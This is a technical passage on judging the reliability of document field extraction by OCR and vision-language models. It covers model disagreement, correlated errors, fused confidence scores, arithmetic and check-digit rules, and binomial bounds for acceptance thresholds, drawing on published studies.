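Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the stronger model in step 5 contributes. On OCRBench, a set of 1,000 questions about text in images with one point for each, the results were:

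| Configuration | Score | Inputs sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 852 | 0% |
| Best single model | 888 | 0% |
| Merged readings, no routing | 902 | 0% |
| Merged readings with routing | 907 | 7.3% |

Routing added 5 points to 902. The system escalated about 73 questions for a net gain of five correct answers, or about one for every 15 escalations. Most of the improvement came from merging. The best configuration scored 922. The paper's headline gain of 8.2% is measured against the average single model; the gain over the best single model is 3.8%.

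Merging doesn't always help. Of the 2,024 possible groups of three drawn from 24 models, 66% beat their best member on OCRBench. With groups of five, the share rose to 91%. On another benchmark, CC-OCR, three merged groups scored between 0.7 points below and 0.1 points above their best member.

The small share of escalated inputs is specific to OCRBench, where good models already answer almost nine in ten questions correctly. On the harder OCRBench-V2, the researchers compared answers by their embeddings. With a threshold of 0.95, the system sent 11.5% of Gemini Pro's questions and 15.0% of GPT-4o's to be rewritten, which raised accuracy by 1.6 and 3.8 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.6, it sent 66% and 71%, for gains of 5.4 and 7.7 points, so the stronger model meant for hard cases handled most of the questions.

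Close agreement on this benchmark also did not guarantee a right answer. In a separate filtering test, Gemini Pro averaged 0.52 out of 1 over all 10,000 questions, and 0.79 on the 1,041 questions with a disagreement score of 0.1 or less.

### Votes and unanimity

When several readings of a field conflict, software can take a vote or abstain. In *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata*, Naghavi, Hagmann and colleagues (2026) combined the two on CENTURIA, a set of 507 handwritten record cards for pottery from the Roman site of Carnuntum in Austria. They trained two OCR models on 57 cards and tested on the other 450. Each model's transcript went to two extractors, one using fixed rules and the other a language model, which made four pipelines.

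The merging software standardises the four pipelines' values for each field and compares them. If all four match, it accepts the value. If three match, it takes the majority. If they split two against two, a rule for that type of field picks the more reliable pipeline, or the card goes to a person if there is no such rule. Any disagreement about years in publication references or percentages in radius measurements goes to a person, because none of the four pipelines reads these reliably.

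The software accepted 254 of the 450 cards, and 95.5% of the field values on them were right. The other 196 cards, or 43.6%, needed review. A card needs review if even one field is unresolved, so the share of cards in review is much larger than the share of fields in dispute.

| Outcome for a field | Share of values that were right |
|---|---|
| All four pipelines match | 98.7% |
| Three of four match | 55.9% |
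| Two against two, settled by a rule | 43.0% |

When three pipelines agreed against the fourth, they were right little more than half the time, even though each pipeline alone got between 87% and 92% of fields right. This is because all four agree on almost any legible field, so a single dissent marks a field as hard. The votes and rules settled only 206 fields, but these caused most of the remaining errors on the accepted cards. For identifiers and amounts, it therefore seems sensible to treat a two-to-one split, such as INV-10482 against INV-10432, as a reason to check the value rather than accept the majority.

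Even when all four pipelines agreed on a value, they were occasionally wrong (about 33 of 2,524 values). On one faded card, both OCR models read a height of 1.6 cm as 16, and all four pipelines repeated the tenfold error. The pipelines were not independent, because each transcript fed two of them and both OCR models had learned from the same 57 cards. With the rule-based extractor, at least one OCR model led to a wrong value in 592 fields, and both did in 356 of these (60%). With the language model as extractor, the proportion was 71%. Naghavi and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate reliability for these reasons and because the extraction rules had helped to produce the reference labels.

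### Agreeing that there is something to read

Models can be compared on whether they report that the document contains an answer, which is simpler than comparing the values they extract. An invoice may have no purchase order number, and if a model supplies one anyway, more careful reading would not fix the error.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested this on 614 questions about written radiology reports, including 154 that the reports do not answer. Thirteen language models each either quoted a passage from the report or declined to answer. The consensus gate then kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered, whether or not they quoted the same passage. It never overrode a model that had declined. The researchers chose the required number of models on half of the reports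 and measured the effect on the other half, to avoid tuning that number on the test data. They repeated this for 200 random splits.

Without the gate, the models answered an average of 17% of the unanswerable questions. The gate lowered this false-answer rate by 4 percentage points but made the models decline 1 percentage point more of the answerable questions. Over the whole test, that is about six fewer false answers and roughly five more answerable questions declined per model. The overall F1 score did not change detectably.

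The models with the most false answers improved most. DeepSeek V3.2, which answered 26% of the unanswerable questions on its own, improved by 14 points. A single partner model was a less discriminating filter. In the median pairing, false answers fell by 5 points, but F1 dropped by 0.013 because the partner rejected more good answers. The full gate takes 13 model calls per question, which is hard to justify for routine invoices. Sinha and McDonald present it as evidence that the decision to answer can improve separately from the quality of the answers, not as a system ready for use.

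### Scoring one model's answer with another

A second model can also check a reading without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give a second model the question together with the first model's answer and record the probability that it assigns to each token of that answer. If *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are those probabilities, then

cross-model perplexity = exp[−(log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + … + log *q*ₙ) / *n*].

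Cross-model perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a second model assigns to the tokens of the first model's output. The same geometric mean, taken over the first model's own probabilities, serves as a confidence score for a single model. A perplexity near 1 means that the second model would probably have written the same thing. It is quick to compute because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in one pass, but must write a new text one token at a time.

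On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The gain was largest where the first model was confidently wrong. When Qwen-7B checked the answers of OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another developer, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than chance.

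However, simply having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers worked at least as well. For pairs whose accuracies differ by more than 5 percentage points, the mean AUROCs were:

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA without source text | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Match between the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

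For most extraction fields, comparing answers is probably better than using perplexity. The second VLM has to process the page image either way, and generating a nine-character invoice number adds little computation. Perplexity would save more on long transcriptions, but Gorbett and Jana tested only text models of up to 8 billion parameters, not document images.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, which can hide a single wrong digit. With eight tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one at 0.01, perplexity is only 1.7, so the lowest token probability is worth recording here too. Perplexity can also be too high for a correct answer, since the second model may assign it a low probability merely because it would have worded the answer differently.

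Comparing models fails to detect errors when the second model makes the same mistakes as the first. Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B had almost the same accuracy on TriviaQA, and when Qwen checked Mistral's answers, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity was 0.42, slightly worse than chance. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same questions. Cross-model agreement is therefore better as an addition to the first model's confidence than as a replacement for it, and can be one of many features in a combined score.

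### Agreement on a wrong answer

Agreement between models gives less protection against errors when the models often make the same mistake. Suppose two models each misread 5% of 10,000 invoice fields, and the system accepts a value only if both models return it.

If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the fields. Two independent misreadings will often differ, so suppose a tenth of these joint errors match. The models then agree on a wrong value in 0.025% of the fields and on the right value in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The error rate among agreed values is 0.025 ÷ 90.275, or about 0.03%.

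If half of each model's errors are shared and identical, and the rest fall on different fields, the models agree on a wrong value in 2.5% of the fields and on the right value in 92.5%. So 2.6% of the agreed values (2.5 ÷ 95) are wrong.

| Per 10,000 fields | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fields on which the models agree | 9,028 | 9,500 |
| Wrong values among them | 2 or 3 | 250 |
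| Fields on which they disagree | 972 | 500 |
| Selective risk | 0.03% | 2.6% |

The system with shared errors lets through about a hundred times as many wrong values. It also appears to perform better, because it releases more fields and sends fewer to the clerk. A low disagreement rate may mean that both models are accurate or that they make the same errors.

The available measurements suggest that real models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Leaving out the questions that either model got right matters because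 two accurate models would agree most of the time even if their errors were independent.

When both models in a pair were wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

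Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found the same tendency in newer models. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. This may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm, because a measure based on the most popular wrong option is high even by chance when only a few models fail. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

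Both studies used text questions with a short list of options, which makes matching errors more likely than in extraction. Two models that misread a nine-character code at random would almost never produce the same wrong code. Models can still make the same error in extraction, because misreadings are not random. An 8 with a faint left side looks like a 3 to many readers, and a VLM that fills a gap from context will tend to choose a value that another VLM would also be likely to choose. In the pottery records, 60% to 71% of errors fell on the same fields, which is consistent with this, though Naghavi and colleagues do not report how many of those errors were identical. An attacker can also produce agreement with an image designed to mislead several models at once.

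Some shared errors come from the page itself, so using different models would not remove them. For 48 of the 507 pottery cards, the people preparing the data could not determine the correct reading from the scan and had to consult an archaeologist. If a card can't be read with certainty from the scan, agreement between models is weak evidence that their reading is correct.

### Measuring the overlap on one's own documents

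Leaderboard figures show that the problem is real, but they don't show how much the errors of two particular models overlap on a particular company's invoices. To measure that, the company needs a random sample of its own fields, with correct values that people have read from the page. It runs both models on the sample, puts the readings into canonical form and sorts the fields into five groups: both right, only model A wrong, only model B wrong, both wrong with different values, and both wrong with the same value.

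Dividing the size of the last group by the number of fields on which the models agree gives the error rate among agreed values, which was 0.03% or 2.6% in the example. Dividing it by the number of fields that both models got wrong gives the measure that Kim and colleagues used. Comparing the number of joint errors with the number expected if the models erred independently also shows how much their errors overlap. Two models with 5% error rates would be expected to both err on 25 of 10,000 fields, so a count of 250 would show heavy overlap.

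These numbers should be calculated separately for each field type, because two models may share few errors on dates but many on handwritten account numbers.

A third model is a poor substitute for human labels. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same developer, because shared mistakes were marked as correct. Labels produced this way would hide the errors that the company is trying to count.

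If the company already knows each model's error rate, the rate of disagreement on unlabelled documents gives a useful upper limit. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the two error rates and *D* the share of fields on which the models disagree. A field that only one model gets wrong adds one to the errors and one to the disagreements. A field that both get wrong with the same value adds two errors and no disagreement. If both are wrong with different values, that adds two errors and one disagreement. Subtracting one total from the other leaves

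*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *D* = 2 × (same wrong value) + (different wrong values),

so the share of fields with a wrong agreed value is at most (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *D*) / 2. With half of the errors shared, *D* is 5% and the limit is (5 + 5 − 5) / 2, or 2.5%, which is the true figure. With independent errors, *D* is 9.73% and the limit is 0.14%, still low enough to be reassuring.

The limit's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. An error rate of 5% measured on 1,000 fields has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is large enough to make a small overlap hard to distinguish from none. A more direct check is to have people read a random sample of the agreed values. If 2.6% of these are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 26 errors. If the sample contains none, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Showing with the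 same confidence that the rate is below about 0.03% would take a sample of about 10,000 agreed values with no errors.

Staff who check only the fields where models disagree will never see the errors that the models agree on. To find those errors, staff have to check a sample of the fields that the system would have released.

### Choosing models that err differently

Picking models from different companies helps less than one might expect. On the Hugging Face questions, average agreement on wrong answers was 42%. Agreement was 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. In the Colombian law test, Manrique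 and colleagues found that models grouped more by ability than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence from OCR is thin. When Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-72B's outputs with those of models from other families, the disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.923, practically the same as the 0.918 it had with other Qwen models.

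Using systems that work differently may matter more than using systems from different makers. A traditional OCR engine mainly confuses letters that look alike, while a VLM may also replace an unusual string with a likely one. The results of Karamolegkou and colleagues on altered Greek and Arabic letters fit this contrast. Pairing the two should therefore expose many of the errors that a VLM makes by guessing from context, but this needs to be measured before anyone relies on it.

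The models should also share as few steps as possible. If both receive the same over-compressed scan, they lose the same detail, and if both extract values from one OCR transcript, they inherit its mistakes. Neither model should see the other's reading before writing its own, because the comparison depends on the readings being independent.

A less accurate second model can be more useful if its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose the second model misreads 15% of the fields and, as before, the two models give the same wrong value in a tenth of the fields they both misread. They then agree on about 8,080 of the 10,000 fields, of which 7 or 8 are wrong, and disagree on about 1,920. At $50 for a wrong value and $1 for a check, errors and checks together cost about $2,300 a day. The second model with a 5% error rate, which shares half its errors with the first, leaves only 500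 fields to check but lets 250 errors through, for a daily cost of $13,000. Both options cost less than releasing everything the first model reads, which would cost $25,000 a day.

The calculation assumes that the weaker model's errors are independent, which is the hardest condition to meet. Accurate models also have an advantage that the correlation figures don't show. Two models that are each wrong on 1% of fields can agree on a wrong value for at most 1% of fields, even if all their errors are identical. A company choosing a second model should therefore run each candidate on the same labelled fields and count how often it agrees with the first model on a wrong value and how often the two disagree. It can then multiply these counts by what an error and a check cost it, and compare the totals.

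## Combining confidence, disagreement and checks against the document

Even a well-chosen second model will share some errors with the first. Checks against the document can expose some of these errors by showing that a value appears nowhere on the page, sits in an unusual place, or doesn't add up with the amounts around it. No single check is reliable enough, so a fusion model combines the checks with confidence and disagreement scores to estimate the probability that a field is correct. The system can then compare that probability with a threshold.

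### From several weak signals to one probability

Suppose 95% of a company's invoice fields are right, so the odds that a field is right are 19 to 1. The company has three checks, none of them very strong:

| Check | Right fields that pass | Wrong fields that pass | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears in the OCR text | 96% | 40% | × 2.4 |
| The value sits in the usual place | 90% | 30% | × 3 |
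| A second model returns the same value | 95% | 20% | × 4.75 |

Passing the best single check cuts the chance of error from 5% to 1.1%. If all three checks pass, the odds that the field is correct rise to 19 × 2.4 × 3 × 4.75, or 650 to 1, and the chance of error falls to 0.15%. If all three fail, the field is almost certainly wrong.

Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the checks are independent among correctly extracted fields and also among incorrectly extracted ones. In practice the checks share some errors. For example, a smudge that turns a 7 into a 1 may mislead both the OCR software and the second model. If the OCR match gave no information beyond the second model's agreement, the true chance of error would be 0.37%, more than double the calculated figure.

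Designers therefore usually train a classifier on labelled fields that learns how the signals overlap. Boosted decision trees are a common choice. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether two models agree and whether the print is taller than a certain number of pixels, and raises or lowers the estimate accordingly. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left.

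Each training example contains one field's signals and a label for whether the extracted value was right. Wrong fields are scarce. Kumar trained a fusion model on 1,072 fields, of which about 285 were wrong. At a 5% error rate, a company would need to label about 5,700 fields to collect as many errors. It also needs separate labelled fields to set the threshold and test the result, and should keep all fields from one document in the same set because they share a scan and a layout.

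Old records can supply labels, but they also contain mistakes. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, found major errors in the supposedly correct values of every public dataset of this kind that they studied. Their method, CONSTRUCT, needs no training labels. It makes five calls to a checking model with different instructions, some asking about the whole output and others about each field, and averages the scores. On four sets of text documents, it was better at ranking right outputs above wrong ones than token probabilities or a single judge. But because it takes a plain average, it cannot learn to give more weight to the signals that work best on a particular company's documents. Goh and Mueller designed the scores to detect errors, not to serve as calibrated probabilities.

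To score a whole document, CONSTRUCT also takes the harmonic mean of its field scores, which is low if any one field scores badly. Nine fields at 0.99 and one at 0.10 have an ordinary mean of 0.90 but a harmonic mean of 0.52. This matters because a single wrong field makes the document wrong. On texts containing personal details, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of documents entirely right.

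### Checking where a value sits on the page

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, describe a fusion system from the Singapore bank OCBC. It works as follows:

1. A VLM reads the page image with a list of fields, and returns a value and a stated confidence for each.
2. Separate OCR software records the words on the page and their positions. The system puts these words and the VLM's value into canonical form and looks for matches. Finding none is a strong sign of error, while finding several leaves the value's source ambiguous.
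3. Eleven perception features describe legibility. They include the sharpness and height of the print, the share of easily confused characters such as 0 and O, the edit distance between the VLM's value and the OCR text, and the stated confidence.
4. Fifteen layout features describe whether the value sits where that field normally appears.
5. Eight validation features cover format, plausible range, arithmetic, checksums and agreement with a second VLM.
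6. LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, turns the 34 features into a probability.

The system then compares the probability with a threshold, which it sets on labelled fields to control the error rate among released values.

The layout features need the most machinery. For each match on the page, the software looks for a nearby label, preferring the closest word to the left on the same line and then a word directly above. It records the value's position relative to that label:

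*z* = (centre of value − centre of label) ÷ height of label.

Dividing by the label's height makes the measure independent of the scan's size. The software then retrieves the 50 past pages whose text occupies the most similar areas. It estimates how likely *z* is from the field's positions on those pages, giving closer matches more weight. If it finds no similar pages, it uses the field's usual position across all past documents.

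A value that occurs *k* times on the page gets the logarithm of its average probability density:

*s* = log{[*p*(*z*₁) + … + *p*(*z*ₖ)] ÷ *k*}.

Using the highest density instead would favour any wrong value that happened to have one copy in a plausible place.

In one of the study's examples, Gemini returned 08/06/2020 as the issue date of a broadcast confirmation, with a stated confidence of 0.995. A sharper scan could not have prevented this error, because the date was legible but was the date the page was printed, shown in the footer. The fusion model gave Gemini's answer a score of 0.083 and Qwen's correct answer, 07/21/2020, a score of 0.943.

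Jin and colleagues tested the system on three public document sets with two VLMs, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Stated confidence and agreement among five samples had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74. Fusion raised this to between 0.91 and 0.997, which the paper's summary gives as 0.90–0.99. With a target of at most 10% errors among released values, the VLMs' own signals released 0.1% to 7.0% of fields, and the full system with both VLMs released 49% to 72%:

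| Documents | Fields right before selection | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, full system | Released at 10% target | Released at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices (DocILE) | 52–54% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.915 | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| Synthetic invoices (FATURA) | 60–64% | 0.60–0.61 | 0.997 | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| Advertising forms (VRDU) | 63–64% | 0.55–0.60 | 0.928 | 70.8% | 41.3% |

The near-perfect result on synthetic invoices probably reflects their regular templates, which make positions easy to learn. SHAP, a method that divides each score among its inputs, attributed 49% of the fusion model's output across the three sets to layout features and 39% to perception features. Stated confidence ranked in the middle. These shares show which features the trees relied on, but not how much AUROC would fall without them.

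### What a 10% error target is worth

Jin and colleagues describe a single wrongly approved value as a critical financial and compliance error, but a 10% target allows one in ten released values to be wrong. The company in the running example, whose model misreads 5% of fields, could meet that target by releasing every value.

The real invoices had about ten labelled fields each. At the 10% target, the system would release about five of these, with up to one wrong value for every two invoices. At 5%, it would release about three, with up to one wrong value for every seven invoices. Either way, a clerk would still have to open most invoices.

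In the running example, an error costs as much as 50 checks. Releasing values at a 10% error rate saves money only if an error costs less than ten checks, and at a 5% rate only if it costs less than twenty. A bank that pays from these values would need a much stricter target, and Jin and colleagues report no target below 5%.

Coverage is low partly because the extraction makes many errors. Gemini got 53.8% of the real invoice fields right, so even a score that perfectly separated right readings from wrong ones could release only 59.8% of its readings at a 10% error rate. Fusion on Gemini's readings alone released 42.6%. The strict matching rules may also overstate the harm, because they count a vendor name with an extra station call sign as wrong. A bank whose forms are easier to read could release more at the same target, but it would have to measure this on those forms.

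### Two different prompts to one model

A second reading can come from the same model. Kumar's system, ExtractConf, sends GPT-4o two prompts that tend to produce different mistakes. The Hunter prompt asks for the value of each named field, which encourages the model to supply something even when the field is missing. The Mapper prompt asks it to scan the document and list the values it finds, so the model is more likely to overlook inconspicuous ones. If Hunter returns a due date and Mapper lists none, there is more reason to doubt the date.

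ExtractConf combines 40 features in another boosted-tree program, CatBoost. They cover token probabilities and entropy from both prompts, OCR confidence, image sharpness, the field's type, and whether the two readings match. The system also measures how far apart on the page the two readings appear to originate, since values from different places may match by coincidence.

Kumar tested the system on 267 fields from DocILE:

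| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability, no training | 0.705 |
| Agreement of five samples, no training | 0.744 |
| Trained on log-probability and entropy | 0.880 |
| Trained on OCR features | 0.896 |
| Trained on everything except Mapper | 0.911 |
| Trained on all 40 features | 0.928 |

Much of the improvement came from training on labels. A classifier that used only token statistics and field types reached an AUROC of 0.880, although the average log-probability had looked like a weak signal. The test had only about 71 wrong fields, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The trained classifiers' advantage over the untrained signals is far larger than that, but the 0.017 gain from adding Mapper could be chance.

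The paper's claim of 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage is impossible on this test set. About 196 of the 267 fields were right. At 80% coverage the system accepts 214 fields, so even a perfect ranking would reach only 196 ÷ 214, or 91.6%. Elsewhere, Kumar gives 99.1% as the accuracy of the "top confidence band", which makes more sense. Since no more than 196 accepted fields can be right, that figure can only come from one error among 106 to 117 accepted fields, or 40% to 44% coverage. One error in a group that small is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 5%.

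Another headline figure, a 70% reduction in risk, has a similar problem. It compares the areas under two risk-coverage curves, 0.145 for log-probability and 0.043 for ExtractConf. If *e* is the share of wrong fields, the average marginal risk over all coverage levels is

*e*²/2 + *e*(1 − *e*)(1 − AUROC).

With 26.6% errors and an AUROC of 0.928, the area under the marginal risk curve is 0.049. Selective risk is never lower than marginal risk, so the area under the selective risk curve cannot be 0.043. The AUROC is still good evidence that the score ranks fields well, but a company should not plan its staffing around the other two figures.

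The raw scores are also not reliable probabilities. Their expected calibration error was 0.199 and fell to 0.034 after Kumar corrected them on separate labelled data.

### Rebuilding the content and comparing it with the page

Another check, used in *RaV-IDP* (Jha, 2026), converts an extracted table back into an image and compares it with the original part of the page. A missing column or shifted row should make the two look different. The comparison must use the original image, because a wrong table will always match an image made from itself.

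For tables, the full score is

0.4 × visual similarity + 0.6 × [0.2 × match in rows and columns + 0.8 × (1 − character error rate)].

The character error rate comes from comparing the extracted cells with a separate OCR reading of the original image. For ordinary text, Jha skips the picture and compares the extraction with another OCR reading or, in a digital PDF, with the text stored in the file. The text check is therefore a form of model comparison, and it too misses mistakes that appear in both readings. Very faint print can also cause false alarms, because the second reading may be wrong when the extraction is right.

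Jha measured how closely the scores tracked true quality, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.800 on 500 tables, where the test omitted visual similarity, and 0.611 on 100 scanned forms. The highest figure, 0.877 on text from digital PDFs, is less informative because the stored text served as both the reference for the score and the correct answer, which almost guaranteed a strong correlation.

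The project also measured the effect of discarding everything that fails the check. Jha tried to use the extracted content to answer 300 questions about scanned documents. Without the check, 44.3% were answerable. When the system dropped the failed items without replacing them, this fell to 14.3%. When it sent them to GPT-4.1 instead, 44.7% were answerable, barely more than without the check. The thresholds were probably too strict for scans, since only 6% of the scanned forms passed in a separate test.

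### Arithmetic rules and check digits

Business documents contain relationships that software can test without looking at the image again. On an invoice, the total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. Lonkar lists similar equations for payslips, loans and bank statements. Ordinary code should do the calculation even if a language model helps write the rule. In *LAVA* (2026), a system for auditing financial documents, one model writes the formula, a second checks it, and a Python program computes the result.

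Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, tested such rules on receipts. They required each value to appear in the OCR text, then checked the sums with a tolerance of 0.5%. For a small language model that they had trained on labelled receipts, the results per 100 receipts from the CORD dataset were:

| | Passed the rules | Failed the rules |
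|---|---|---|
| Every field right | 71 | 3 |
| At least one field wrong | 14 | 12 |

The rules caught fewer than half of the receipts with errors. Of the harder SROIE receipts, 46.4% passed the rules, but only a quarter of those were entirely correct.

Errors can pass the checks for several reasons. The software skips a rule if one of its fields is missing, so a model that extracts less also breaks fewer rules. The arithmetic checks do not cover names and dates. A 0.5% tolerance allows a difference of €6.25 on a total of €1,250. A VLM that fills in an illegible total by adding up the line items will pass the check that should expose the guess.

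Correct readings can also fail these checks. Even after Hemmer and colleagues had corrected the labels by hand, 3.5% of the CORD receipts and 4.5% of the SROIE receipts broke at least one rule. The most common cause was confusion between commas and periods in numbers, but some receipts were cut off or faded, and a few shops had made addition errors. Lonkar therefore recommends distinguishing inconsistencies in the document from those the system introduced. A failed sum is a reason to check the page, and software should not change a figure just to make the total match.

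A failed sum check doesn't show which number is wrong, but overlapping totals can narrow it down. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025), budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka gave totals at several levels, which allowed the researchers to trace failures to particular pages and rows.

Check digits are stronger evidence because the issuer adds them to catch copying errors. To check an international bank account number (IBAN), software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a two-digit number, and divides by 97. The remainder must be 1. One wrong digit, or a swap of two neighbouring digits, always changes the remainder, and a random number passes only about once in 97 tries. But the customer's IBAN passes just as the supplier's does, so the system still has to check that it took the number from the right place. *Zero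 Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a scoring system that gives an amount a lower score if it is on the page but not beside a label such as "Amount Due:".

In the OCBC study, rules added little because the errors usually had a valid format and the documents contained no identifiers with check digits. Jin and colleagues expect rules to matter more for trade orders, which contain IBANs and securities codes.

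### Choosing between two values or declining both

When two models disagree, a fusion model can score both values and keep the higher-scoring one. The OCBC system does this, and adding a second VLM raised its coverage on real invoices from 39–43% to 49% at the 10% target. The AUROC barely changed, so the gain probably came from replacing wrong values with right ones. Jin and colleagues don't compare this method with abstaining whenever the models disagree, and their figures don't separate the benefit of choosing between values from the benefit of using agreement as a feature.

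In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two models extract 384 fields from eight papers on knee surgery. A surgeon in training graded each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The two models received different grades on 26 fields, and choosing the better answer each time would have given a fully correct answer on 24 of them.

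A perfect method of choosing between the models would therefore have got nearly all of these fields right. Always choosing the same model would have done little better than a coin toss, because GPT-5.2 was the correct one 13 times and Gemini 3 Pro 11 times. On another 43 fields, neither model was fully correct and both received the same grade, so no method of choosing could have helped. According to the study's breakdown, at least one model was fully correct on 339 fields, or 88.3%, although its abstract gives 95.1%.

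The better of two values may still be too uncertain to release. Two different values for one field cannot both be right, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Under the 2% limit from the running example, the system can release one value only if the other has at most a 2% chance of being right. In four examples from Jin and colleagues, the fusion model picked the right value each time, with scores of 0.80 to 0.95, but all four would still go to a clerk under that limit.

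In those examples, the two scores sum to between 1.03 and 1.15, so they cannot all be accurate probabilities. Keeping the higher of two imperfect scores also tends to favour overestimates. The company should therefore set its threshold using labelled fields that have gone through the choosing step. If neither value passes, the system should decline and keep both readings for the reviewer.

### Unfamiliar templates

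Modern extraction models often still work when a new supplier's invoice puts every field in a new place. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026), an older classifier had a precision of 91.9% on templates it had trained on and 67.2% on a new one. Gemini and Mistral reached 95.2% and 91.5% on templates unlike the examples in their prompts.

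A fusion model may adapt less well to new layouts than the extraction model, because some of its signals depend on past layouts. In the OCBC system, the number of similar past pages was the most influential feature, and a low number reduced the score. Jin and colleagues therefore expect documents with new templates to go to people and then join the collection of past pages, so that a template becomes familiar after a few occurrences. They do not report error rates or coverage separately for new and familiar templates, so they have not shown that this happens in practice.

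Kumar tested a larger change by applying the invoice-trained ExtractConf to 828 fields from receipts. Its AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.858, which is still useful for ranking. Its expected calibration error was 0.237, so the scores could not be used directly as probabilities. Correcting them on labelled receipts reduced the error to 0.025. Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough for this correction. However, the test used five-fold cross-validation, which normally fits each correction on about 660 of the 828 fields and tests it on the other 165 or so.

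A company can run a similar test before it meets a new supplier by leaving all invoices from some suppliers out of the training data and the collection of past pages, then measuring coverage and errors on those invoices separately. A random split would put invoices from the same supplier in both the training and test data, and so overstate how well the system handles new templates.

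## Setting an acceptance threshold from labelled examples

A fused score ranks the fields, but the company still has to choose the lowest score it will accept. Usually it labels a calibration set, a sample of fields whose correct values people have read from the page, and chooses a threshold that meets the error target on that sample. Unless the company allows for chance variation in the sample, this threshold tends to let through more errors than intended.

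### Why the best-looking threshold is too lenient

Suppose the company wants at most 1% errors among released fields. A threshold with a true error rate of 1.5% is too loose, but it has a 34% chance of producing three or fewer errors on 300 accepted fields, which would appear to meet the target. The risk is greater if the company tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that appears to meet the target, because this favours thresholds that produced few errors on this sample by luck, which will not carry over to new invoices.

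In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing a threshold, using 3,000 claims that a photograph contains a certain object. They split the claims in half at random 300 times, chose a threshold on one half and checked it on the other. When they required only the observed error rate to meet the target, the error rate on the other half exceeded the target in 47% to 55% of the splits, though some of these cases would be chance variation in the second half. When they required an upper bound on the error rate to meet the target, and corrected for the number of rules tried, no split exceeded the target. This stricter method reduced coverage from 45% to 32% at a 10% target and from 37% to 6% at a 5% target.

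### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the company fixes one threshold before looking at any labels, and *n* calibration fields pass it, *k* of them wrong. If the fields are independent and the true selective risk is *r*, the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer is

*P*(*k* or fewer) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *r*ʲ × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* fields out of *n*.

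This chance falls as *r* rises, and the upper bound *U* is the value of *r* at which it equals δ, the chance of failure that the company accepts, here 5%. If the true risk were higher than *U*, a sample with so few errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. The bound therefore falls below the true risk in at most 5% of calibration sets. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and no tighter one is possible from the error count alone.

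With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − *U*)ⁿ = δ. To certify a risk of at most 1% with 95% certainty, the company needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes at least 299 accepted fields without an error. The required number is roughly 3 divided by the target risk, so a 5% target needs 59 fields and a 0.1% target needs 2,995.

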